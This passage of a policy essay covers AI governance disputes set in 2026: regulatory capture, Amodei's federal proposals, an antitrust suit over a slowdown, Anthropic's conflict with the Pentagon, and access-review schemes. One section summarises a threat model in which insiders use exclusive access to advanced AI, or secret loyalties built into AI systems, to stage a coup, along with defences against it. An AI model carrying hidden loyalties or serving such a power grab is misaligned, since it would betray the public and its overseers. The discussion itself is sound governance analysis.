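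Exempting small companies also carries a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that people can download and alter. If a company with $400 million in revenue published a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a law aimed only at large developers would not cover it. Legislators therefore have to choose how much of that risk to accept in return for more competition.

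### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulating only a few large companies does not prevent regulatory capture, and it could make capture easier, because officials would deal mainly with the same firms. Those firms have the most money at stake and can pay for lobbyists. They also know more about their models than any official does. An agency needs staff who understand how companies train frontier models, and it will find many of them at the companies it regulates. Officials who hope to work for those companies later may hesitate to offend them.

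Companies can also propose rules that match what they already do. For example, a law might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic could comply with almost no effort because it hosts its models, but a developer that publishes weights could never comply. The law would therefore remove the alternatives that limit a hosting company's power over its customers.

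Developers were quick to propose AI laws in 2026. One published a blueprint for federal law the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in the same week that OpenAI's Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the blueprint would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and stop states from making their own. Large developers were already complying with those laws or preparing to, so the new standard would have required little more of them and protected them from stricter state rules. The blueprint would also have strengthened CAISI, the government's testing body, a provision that is hard to explain as an attempt to escape scrutiny.

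Large companies also had better access to officials. Stan reported that several of them saw the White House's secret framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

Research on capture in AI policy has found more concern about weak rules than about heavy ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Experts mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers pay attention to) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the management of information in 9.

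These interviews record the beliefs of a small group of experts, so they cannot establish that a company's influence changed any particular law. But they suggest that rules companies have shaped in their own interest may be too weak, as well as too expensive for small firms to follow. For example, California's legislators reduced SB 53's penalties before passing it, which helped large developers without harming small ones. The legislators may have had reasons other than company influence.

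The administration's interest in letting the industry write its own standards makes capture a more immediate concern. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. It argues that the organisation could be guarded against capture by having a government agency supervise it and letting members appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. These safeguards would protect a member that the others treated unfairly, but they would do less for customers and small developers unless those groups also had seats or a right to appeal.

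### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei set out five principles for federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down enough to manage the risks, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise."

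One way to test the charge is to ask how each proposal would burden Anthropic and what the company could gain from it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposals in detail.

| Proposal | Likely cost to Anthropic | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small, since it already writes risk reports | Competitors that do less would have to catch up |
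| Mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, with government power to block releases, training and internal use | Potentially very large | A defined procedure instead of another sudden order like the one in June |
| Embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access | Small, since METR already has this | Competitors would have to open up too |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors | Large while Anthropic has one of the strongest models | Competitors would have to wait as well |
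| Limits on how fast abilities advance across the industry | Later sales of better models | Its lead might last longer |

The proposals on risk assessments and embedded evaluators are the most open to the charge of regulatory capture, because they would make Anthropic's own practices compulsory for other developers. They could still be good policy, because a company that has tried a safeguard knows something about whether it works, and competitors that skip it gain an unfair advantage.

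The power to block a model is much harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic has already had two models offline for 19 days, and this proposal would extend the government's power to models it uses only internally. Amodei asks for an administrative process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but this would help every other developer as much as Anthropic.

The effect of the waiting period depends on how Congress writes it. VandeHei and Allen put it at 60 to 90 days. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, a competitor slightly behind could keep using its best model for research while Anthropic waited. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a leader's advantage. If every new model from a large developer had to wait, the companies would probably stay in the same order.

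Anthropic has accepted a milder version for itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This slows Anthropic's own development, but the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period in the legislative proposal, which suggests that Anthropic is unwilling to accept the full delay unless its competitors do too.

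Industry-wide limits on progress could favour whoever is ahead when the limits begin. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed, after Amodei's first essay in September, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks when the second essay appeared. An investor might welcome a slower race if it let the company spend less on each new model and sell it for longer.

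Anthropic stands to gain most clearly from measures outside the five principles. To stop China from catching up during a slowdown, Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation. These would weaken Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are some of the best alternatives for customers who don't want to depend on Anthropic. The security case for these measures is serious, but they would reduce competition even if every American start-up were exempt from the rest of the plan.

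Amodei also wants states to stay free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection would usually avoid both proposals. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Different rules in many states would be expensive for Anthropic, though the added fixed costs could be worse for any smaller company the rules covered.

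Sacks is right that a cost per model would favour a company with one model family over a company that maintains dozens. But most small custom models would fall below even the 10²⁵ threshold, and Anthropic's June framework would also exempt any developer that met neither financial test. The companies most likely to suffer in the way Sacks describes are large businesses that have big AI budgets and train many substantial models.

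Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September for relying on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability involves less routine paperwork, and a developer pays mainly when its product causes harm. But it still favours large companies, because a lawsuit they can settle might bankrupt a small one. It also works poorly for a catastrophe that costs more than any developer could pay. As a venture capitalist, Sacks has an interest in keeping costs down for start-ups, just as Amodei has an interest in rules that suit Anthropic.

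Whatever their effect on competition, none of the five principles would oblige a developer to accept a customer or explain a refusal.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on 12 September for slower progress in AI's abilities. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

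The subscribers' worry is reasonable. If one developer delays a better model, its customers can switch to another developer, but switching won't help if all the developers agree to delay. An agreement to slow down for safety could also save the developers a lot of money.

Such an agreement can be hard to prove. US competition law forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade, but companies that say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. In the 1961 *Noerr* case, a dispute between railroads and truckers, the Supreme Court also held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would harm their rivals. Amodei's appeal to Congress is therefore much safer legally than a private promise to OpenAI to hold back a model would be. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training is also lawful if the company made it alone.

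Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A waiver could help developers share warnings about a dangerous technique, but they might also use it as a pretext to coordinate release dates. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption, developers that want a common pace have a strong legal reason to ask Congress to impose that pace.

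## Does government control move the power to the state?

A state has police, armed forces, spies and the power to arrest and punish people who disobey it, none of which an AI company has. If officials also decided who could use the strongest AI, they could keep its most useful abilities for themselves and deny them to political opponents, journalists or a suspicious legislature. Taking access decisions away from companies might therefore create a more dangerous concentration of power than the one it was meant to fix.

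Elections, courts and legislatures limit what officials can do with force. Those limits work partly because leaders need officers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and some may refuse an order that is plainly illegal. AI could weaken this protection by doing these people's jobs.

### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to use such AI for a coup, and that they could do so even in an established democracy.

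Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out. If enough of these people refuse, the dictator falls. The report identifies three ways AI could remove this obstacle: leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people use, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities that would help them stage a coup.

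Exclusive access could develop in two steps. First, one project gets far ahead of the others, perhaps because its AI speeds up its research or because a government merges several projects into one. Then a few executives or officials inside the project reserve the best model for themselves, perhaps for stated security reasons. They could have it design weapons, find holes in military networks and plan a political campaign. A conspiracy that once needed hundreds of experts, any of whom might have warned the public, would need only a handful of people. Their opponents would have no comparable AI to help them respond.

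Project Glasswing was very different from this scenario, because it had about 50 members at first and competitors were only months behind. The scenario requires AI that is much better at planning and persuasion, and probably weapons or robots that can replace soldiers. It also requires a lead that lasts long enough for the plotters to act. Open-weight models make such a lead less likely, though how far they lag behind the best internal models is unknown.

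Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier models with several groups instead of a few insiders. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If an army used models from three companies, for example, a secret loyalty in one company's model would not give anyone control of the whole force.

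These safeguards divide power instead of moving it from companies to the state. A government that took over all access decisions would follow the advice to oversee developers, but it could easily break the advice to share. Stead and Hobbs cover this danger in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which lists taking control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion as one way for a group to gain a sudden advantage in AI. They call Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department a warning shot.

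### The limits Anthropic would not drop

Shevlane suggested that under structured access, developers could refuse governments that want AI for repression. It is easier to imagine a company refusing a foreign dictatorship than refusing its own government, which can punish it for doing so.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's relationship with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and even allowed offensive hacking. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons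 kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. For example, if officials may lawfully buy records of people's movements, a promise to obey the law would not stop them from using AI to combine millions of those records into a profile of every citizen.

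Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once a Claude model was running on the department's systems, the company could not read the requests, change the model or shut it down. It had only a contract and the option of withholding newer models, which made this a weak form of structured access. More effective control by a developer would also give a military more reason to refuse it. A developer that hosts a model for a police force can see suspicious requests and cut off the service, but an army has good reason to reject a supplier that could do this during a battle.

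### An ultimatum, then a ban

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

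Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

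Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The ban could have covered the large cloud companies, which serve the military and also sell access to Claude. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

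Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The department formalized the designation on 3 March, relying mainly on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The judge in California found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

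### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had invoked two laws. A district court in California heard the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's orders and to the designation made under an older military procurement law. The challenge to the designation made under a 2018 law on supply chain security went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

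In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models already in use. It argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update, but it accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

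Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his authority. She also accepted that the department could choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She objected to the punishment, which went far beyond the department's purchases.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court did not want to manage how the department obtained vital AI during a military conflict.

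On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert products through deception. She warned that under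 the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in protecting suppliers. But Henderson's warning matters for structured access in general, because the approach relies on developers enforcing limits on use. If the ruling stands, a developer that openly enforces such limits could face the same exclusion as a saboteur.

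The department can meanwhile keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as possible replacements. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

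On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

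### Should a company be able to refuse an elected government?

Voters can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the way they can remove a president. If only a few companies make the best models and each sets its own limits on military use, their executives will make decisions that should belong to elected leaders. Another company might refuse to help defend an ally that its founder dislikes, even if Anthropic's two limits may seem reasonable.

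A supplier's limits on military use also create a practical problem, because no commander would want to depend on calling the supplier for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Amodei has said that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation.

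The democratic argument is weaker when the government can buy from someone else. Anthropic did not try to stop the department from using other models, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A supplier that states its terms and accepts losing the contract is not governing anyone, but it comes closer to doing so if no other supplier has a comparable model, or if it changes the terms after the customer has come to depend on it.

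An elected government also includes Congress, not just the president and the defence secretary. Congress could pass a law that specifically permits or prohibits mass surveillance with AI. Until it does, "all lawful uses" lets the executive do anything that outdated laws don't forbid. A company's refusal can give legislators time to decide, and some public warning that they need to.

The coup scenario is another reason to protect a company's right to refuse. If AI replaces many of the soldiers and officials who might have disobeyed an illegal order, the companies that supply the AI will be among the few remaining groups whose cooperation a leader needs. A government that can ruin these companies for refusing can force them to cooperate.

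But one company's refusal is unreliable protection. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and a future chief executive could drop it. Very few companies would risk billions of dollars in revenue to keep such a rule.

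Shevlane's suggestion therefore works only under certain conditions. A developer can refuse to take part in repression, but it can prevent the repression only if no other supplier will provide a good enough model. It also needs courts that will protect it from retaliation. Lin's ruling fairly describes what each side should be free to do. The government may buy from another company, and the developer may keep its limits without being punished for defending them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the developer's freedom to do so much less secure.

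### China's controls, with fewer independent checks

In *AI's new gatekeepers*, Li (2026) reported in July that the United States and China were both increasing their control over frontier models. Governments increasingly wanted a say in when developers release their models, who may use them, and which abilities stay restricted.

China's government already had a good deal of control. Since August 2023, its rules for generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 would also restrict AI for hacking.

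Some of China's policy serves the same purposes as American policy. Both governments have reason to keep hacking tools away from criminals, and a security assessment can find real faults. The two systems differ most in what a developer or citizen can do when the government abuses its control. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the national legislature does not independently check the Party's power. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

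Suppose Moonshot objected to the Chinese police using its Kimi models to track dissidents. It could hardly expect a judge to block the government's response, as Judge Lin did in California, or opposition politicians to take up its case. It also could not enforce its refusal, because the police could download the published weights. Any developer that publishes its weights, in any country, gives up the ability to cut off a repressive government along with its power over everyone else.

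China has several strong AI developers, and competition among them gives ordinary customers a choice, but it does much less to restrain a state that has authority over all of them. Proposals to divide power over AI usually assume that other institutions already share power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which proposes applying the separation of powers and federalism to AI, acknowledges that these mechanisms "presuppose a governance structure capable of distributing power". The same law letting the state decide who gets access could therefore be fairly safe in one country and dangerous in another.

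### Who ends up with the power?

Control over access can end up with the developer, the executive branch of government, or both working together against everyone else's interests. A check that restrains one of these arrangements may not restrain another.

| Who holds the power | Courts | Legislature | Rival developers | Several agencies that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can enforce contracts and competition law, but a refused customer often has no claim | Can impose duties on developers | Give customers an alternative, if their models are comparable | Make it harder for a developer to win over its regulator |
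| The executive | Can block illegal orders, but often defer on national security | Can limit the use of AI by law and withhold money | Can replace a developer that refuses | Can stop an abuse, if they don't all answer to the same leader |
| Both together | Can act only if someone with a right to sue finds out enough | Can investigate and change the law | Have reason to object if the arrangement excludes them | Can withhold consent, if they are independent of both |

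Competition among developers protects customers from any one developer's arbitrary decisions, but the government is also a customer, so competition makes it harder for a single developer to restrain the state. Windsurf could turn to Google's models when Anthropic cut its supply of Claude, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI when Anthropic refused it. Competition can still help to restrain the state if several developers keep the same limits, but they might need a law for that, since an agreement among competitors could raise antitrust problems.

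Requiring several officials to agree also does little to limit the government's power if they all work for the same person. Before designating a supplier under the older procurement law, the defence secretary must consult other officials, find in writing that no milder measure would be enough, and notify Congress. The department's own rules add a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and his subordinates had completed the paperwork by Tuesday. The government later conceded it had made procedural errors. Outside the department, agencies such as the Treasury followed the president's order without making their own assessments. Requiring agreement would be more effective if one of the bodies answered to Congress, or if the president could not easily dismiss its leaders.

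Courts are slower but did more in this case. Lin's provisional order came about four weeks after the ban and stayed in effect for five months, until her final ruling. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to the government on national security, which shows that protection can depend heavily on which law the government uses and which judges hear the case.

Power shared between a developer and the executive is the hardest to check, because each would otherwise be a check on the other. Suppose officials gave one company protection from competitors and early government contracts, and the company gave officials exclusive use of its best model. The deal would benefit both and harm rival companies, opposition parties and the public. The trusted-partner scheme is much milder, but it also lets a developer and the government choose together who gets a model first, using criteria that nobody else can see.

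Such an arrangement could also stay hidden for a long time. The public knows what Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded of each other largely because their dispute went to court, where the emails and the four-page memo became evidence. Partners satisfied with their deal have no reason to sue, so it would have to be exposed by someone else, such as an employee, a competitor left out of the deal, or a congressional committee with the power to demand the documents.

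## What rules would make access decisions fair and open to challenge?

Suppose a regional water utility asks for access to a model that finds software flaws, and the developer refuses. No frontier AI law in the United States or the European Union entitles the utility to a reason or an appeal, and neither does Executive Order 14409.

Several proposals would help applicants for access. Some would require whoever decides to publish criteria and justify refusals. Others would give the decision to an independent body, create public alternatives so that a refusal does less harm, or require the developer to serve everyone who qualifies.

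### Five questions for a review scheme

In August 2026, as the White House was finishing its secret framework, De Mooy proposed a test for any government review of AI models. De Mooy accepts that such a review is reasonable in principle. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model subject to review? The government should publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence it applies, so that a developer can predict the result before it finishes training.
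2. How long can the review last? There should be a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It should get written reasons, a stated way out of the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.
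5. What will the public learn, and when? It should get at least yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and prompt notice of any restriction.

In an open-ended review, a slow official loses nothing while the developer waits. The time limit makes officials decide or explain if the developer may release the model when time runs out. However, an understaffed office could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model out. De Mooy would let officials extend a restriction if they cite a law and give their grounds. That safeguard works only if a suitable law exists, and the export controls the government used against Anthropic in June were a clumsy substitute for one.

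De Mooy would also require every review to end in one of five ways: the developer may proceed, may proceed with conditions, may release the model to a limited group, must wait a set time while officials gather more evidence, or must accept a restriction under a named law. De Mooy wants published criteria for choosing the limited group but does not draft any. The water utility could check whether it met those criteria, but the appeal in the fourth question is for developers, so the utility would need its own right to be given reasons and to appeal.

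Officials who failed to report would face consequences too. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and publish a log of any extensions they had granted. If they kept failing to report, the scheme would expire or go back to Congress for renewal.

### Policies that developers publish

In a 2024 paper, much of it addressed to AI companies, Kembery and colleagues break an access decision into three parts: which aspect of a model to share (such as its outputs or weights), what people may do with it (such as query or fine-tune it), and which group may do so (such as auditors, researchers or the public). They want evaluators to test the different kinds of access separately, because a model that is safe for the public to query may be dangerous for the public to fine-tune.

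Each company would then publish its criteria for widening access, cutting it back and not releasing a model. Governments could later make this compulsory. Kembery and colleagues also ask governments to consider how to help people who lose access, which most other proposals overlook. The cheapest help would be a notice period before access is cut, except in cases of misuse. Windsurf had less than a week to replace most of its supply of Claude, and 60 days would have given it time to negotiate with other suppliers.

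A company that writes its own access criteria can write them to suit itself. The criteria may also be wrong, because there is little evidence about which kinds of access cause harm, as Kembery and colleagues acknowledge. But secret criteria can be just as mistaken, and outsiders cannot point out the errors. Even a vague published criterion gives a refused applicant something to contest, as long as someone outside the company will hear the challenge.

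### How the United States controls access to dangerous germs

The Federal Select Agent Program, which deals with a much older danger than AI, is a working precedent for access rules. Since 2003 it has controlled who in the United States may hold or use germs and toxins that pose a severe threat, such as anthrax, smallpox and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and an agency of the Department of Agriculture run it together. The figures below come from its annual report for 2024.

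| Stage | How it works | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A laboratory lists the germs, the people, the rooms and the planned work | 230 organisations held a registration at the end of the year |
| Security check | The FBI searches its records on each person who would have access | 8,902 people had approval at the end of the year, and the programme refused 18 |
| Inspection | Officials visit before registering a laboratory and regularly afterwards, sometimes without warning | Officials made 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations |
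| Appeal | A refused person or laboratory can ask for a review | Four people appealed, and none succeeded |

*§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) limits a laboratory's registration certificate to one location, named germs, specific activities and a term of at most three years. The laboratory must also name a "Responsible Official", who answers for its compliance.

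The grounds for refusing a person are public. The eCFR's *§ 73.10 Restricting access to select agents and toxins* requires officials to refuse anyone in certain categories set by statute, such as people convicted of a serious crime. It also lets them refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism, or anyone when refusal is necessary to protect public health and safety. The health and safety ground is broad enough to cover unforeseen cases.

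The germ programme suggests that publishing the criteria for access to powerful AI would help attackers get around some criteria more than others. A would-be terrorist who reads that a conviction leads to refusal still cannot erase the conviction. It is much easier to get around a criterion that requires only a good statement of purpose. The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no known illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since it began. That record doesn't prove that the checks stopped anybody, but it shows that a government can publish its access rules, even for smallpox, without an obvious disaster.

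The appeals process is less impressive. The eCFR's *§ 73.20 Administrative review* gives a laboratory 30 days to appeal and an individual 180. The appeal goes to the health secretary, whose department includes the CDC, so the reviewer is not independent of the agency that made the decision. The secretary's answer is the government's final decision, which normally allows the applicant to go to court. A decision to refuse a laboratory stays in effect in the meantime. All four appeals in 2024 failed, but that is weak evidence about the reviewers, because most of the 18 refusals rested on facts such as a conviction or unlawful presence in the country. Reviewers of AI access decisions would have harder cases if developers could refuse people for seeming untrustworthy.

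An AI scheme would need to decide faster than the germ programme does in its slowest cases. In 2024 the programme approved one laboratory's application from 2019, and at the end of the year two applications from 2022 were still waiting. The programme is quicker where it has set itself a deadline. It aims to send each laboratory its final inspection report within 30 business days, and in 2025 it met that target for 88% of 164 reports. The regulations let the health secretary exempt someone from the rules for 30 days, with one extension, to help in a public health emergency. An AI scheme could similarly give a hospital or utility temporary access during a cyberattack.

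Scale is a bigger problem, because no agency could inspect the hundreds of thousands of users who Anthropic thinks will need the strongest security tools. Record checks are easier to expand, since the programme granted 4,210 approvals to individuals in 2024, including renewals. An AI scheme might use record checks for most applicants and save inspections for those who want a model with the fewest safeguards.

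The germ programme also does not oblige anyone to supply anthrax to a laboratory registered to hold it. A similar scheme for AI would therefore not help the water utility if the government approved the utility but the developer still refused access.

### A duty to serve

English common law long ago required carriers, innkeepers and warehouse keepers to serve the public without discrimination. This duty is called common carriage when it applies to businesses that transport goods, people or messages for the public. The duty to serve protects people with few alternatives, such as a traveller who reaches the only inn at night. American law later imposed similar duties in communications, transport, energy and banking, as The Regulatory Review's *Social Media Deplatforming* (2023) explains.

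In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose that legislators could apply these duties to AI. A company with a general-purpose model would have to offer it to all customers on equal terms, with limited exceptions, and could not favor its own products over competitors'. It would also have to publish its prices and charge every customer according to them. Without the price rule, it could accept the water utility as a customer and then quote a price that no utility could pay.

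Such a rule would probably have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf's access to its models over a reported takeover while it kept supplying its own coding tool. But Anthropic also said it was short of computing power, which a duty to serve wouldn't fix. The rule would have to specify how to ration computing power, perhaps by cutting every customer's share equally or by putting hospitals and utilities first.

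Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that equal treatment is hard to enforce. Regulators have to watch how a company behaves or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Worse service can also be hard to spot, as with the hidden limits on Fable 5.

A simpler rule is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain businesses. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they would have no products of their own to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud computing from models and applications. Separating models from applications would have left Anthropic with no coding tool to favour over Windsurf, though customers might have lost products that work better when one company builds both parts. Separation would not help the water utility, because a company that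 sells only models can still choose its customers.

### Would competition law already require access?

American competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. A Department of Justice report traces this freedom to *Colgate*, a 1919 Supreme Court decision that protects it for private businesses that aren't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Lower courts later developed an exception, the essential facilities doctrine, which can require a monopolist to share something that competitors cannot do without.

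The best-known case is the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI sold long-distance telephone calls but needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. It won a $1.8 billion judgment after a jury trial. The appeals court upheld the finding that AT&T had unlawfully refused to connect MCI, but ordered a new trial on damages. To find such a refusal unlawful, the court required four elements, which Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, quotes in full. The table applies them to two refusals.

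| Element | Windsurf in June 2025 | The water utility, if refused Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Unlikely, since Google and others sold similar models | Arguable for a few months at most |
| A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | Windsurf probably could not train such a model, but it could buy one elsewhere | The utility could not duplicate it, but it isn't a competitor |
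| The monopolist denies it to a competitor | Yes, because Windsurf competed with Claude Code | No |
| The monopolist could feasibly provide it | Disputed, because Anthropic said it lacked computing power | Probably, unless there was a real safety reason to refuse |

The utility has no case because the doctrine protects competitors and the utility only wants to be a customer. Windsurf competed with Anthropic but would struggle to show that Anthropic has a monopoly. The doctrine fits best where one developer has a long lead and refuses access to a company that sells a rival product.

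Even then, a court might not apply the essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had given competing telephone companies poor access to its local network. The court said it had never recognised the doctrine, but did not abolish it. It worried that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges would end up setting prices and terms, which it thought they do badly. It also saw no need for the doctrine where a regulator could already order access.

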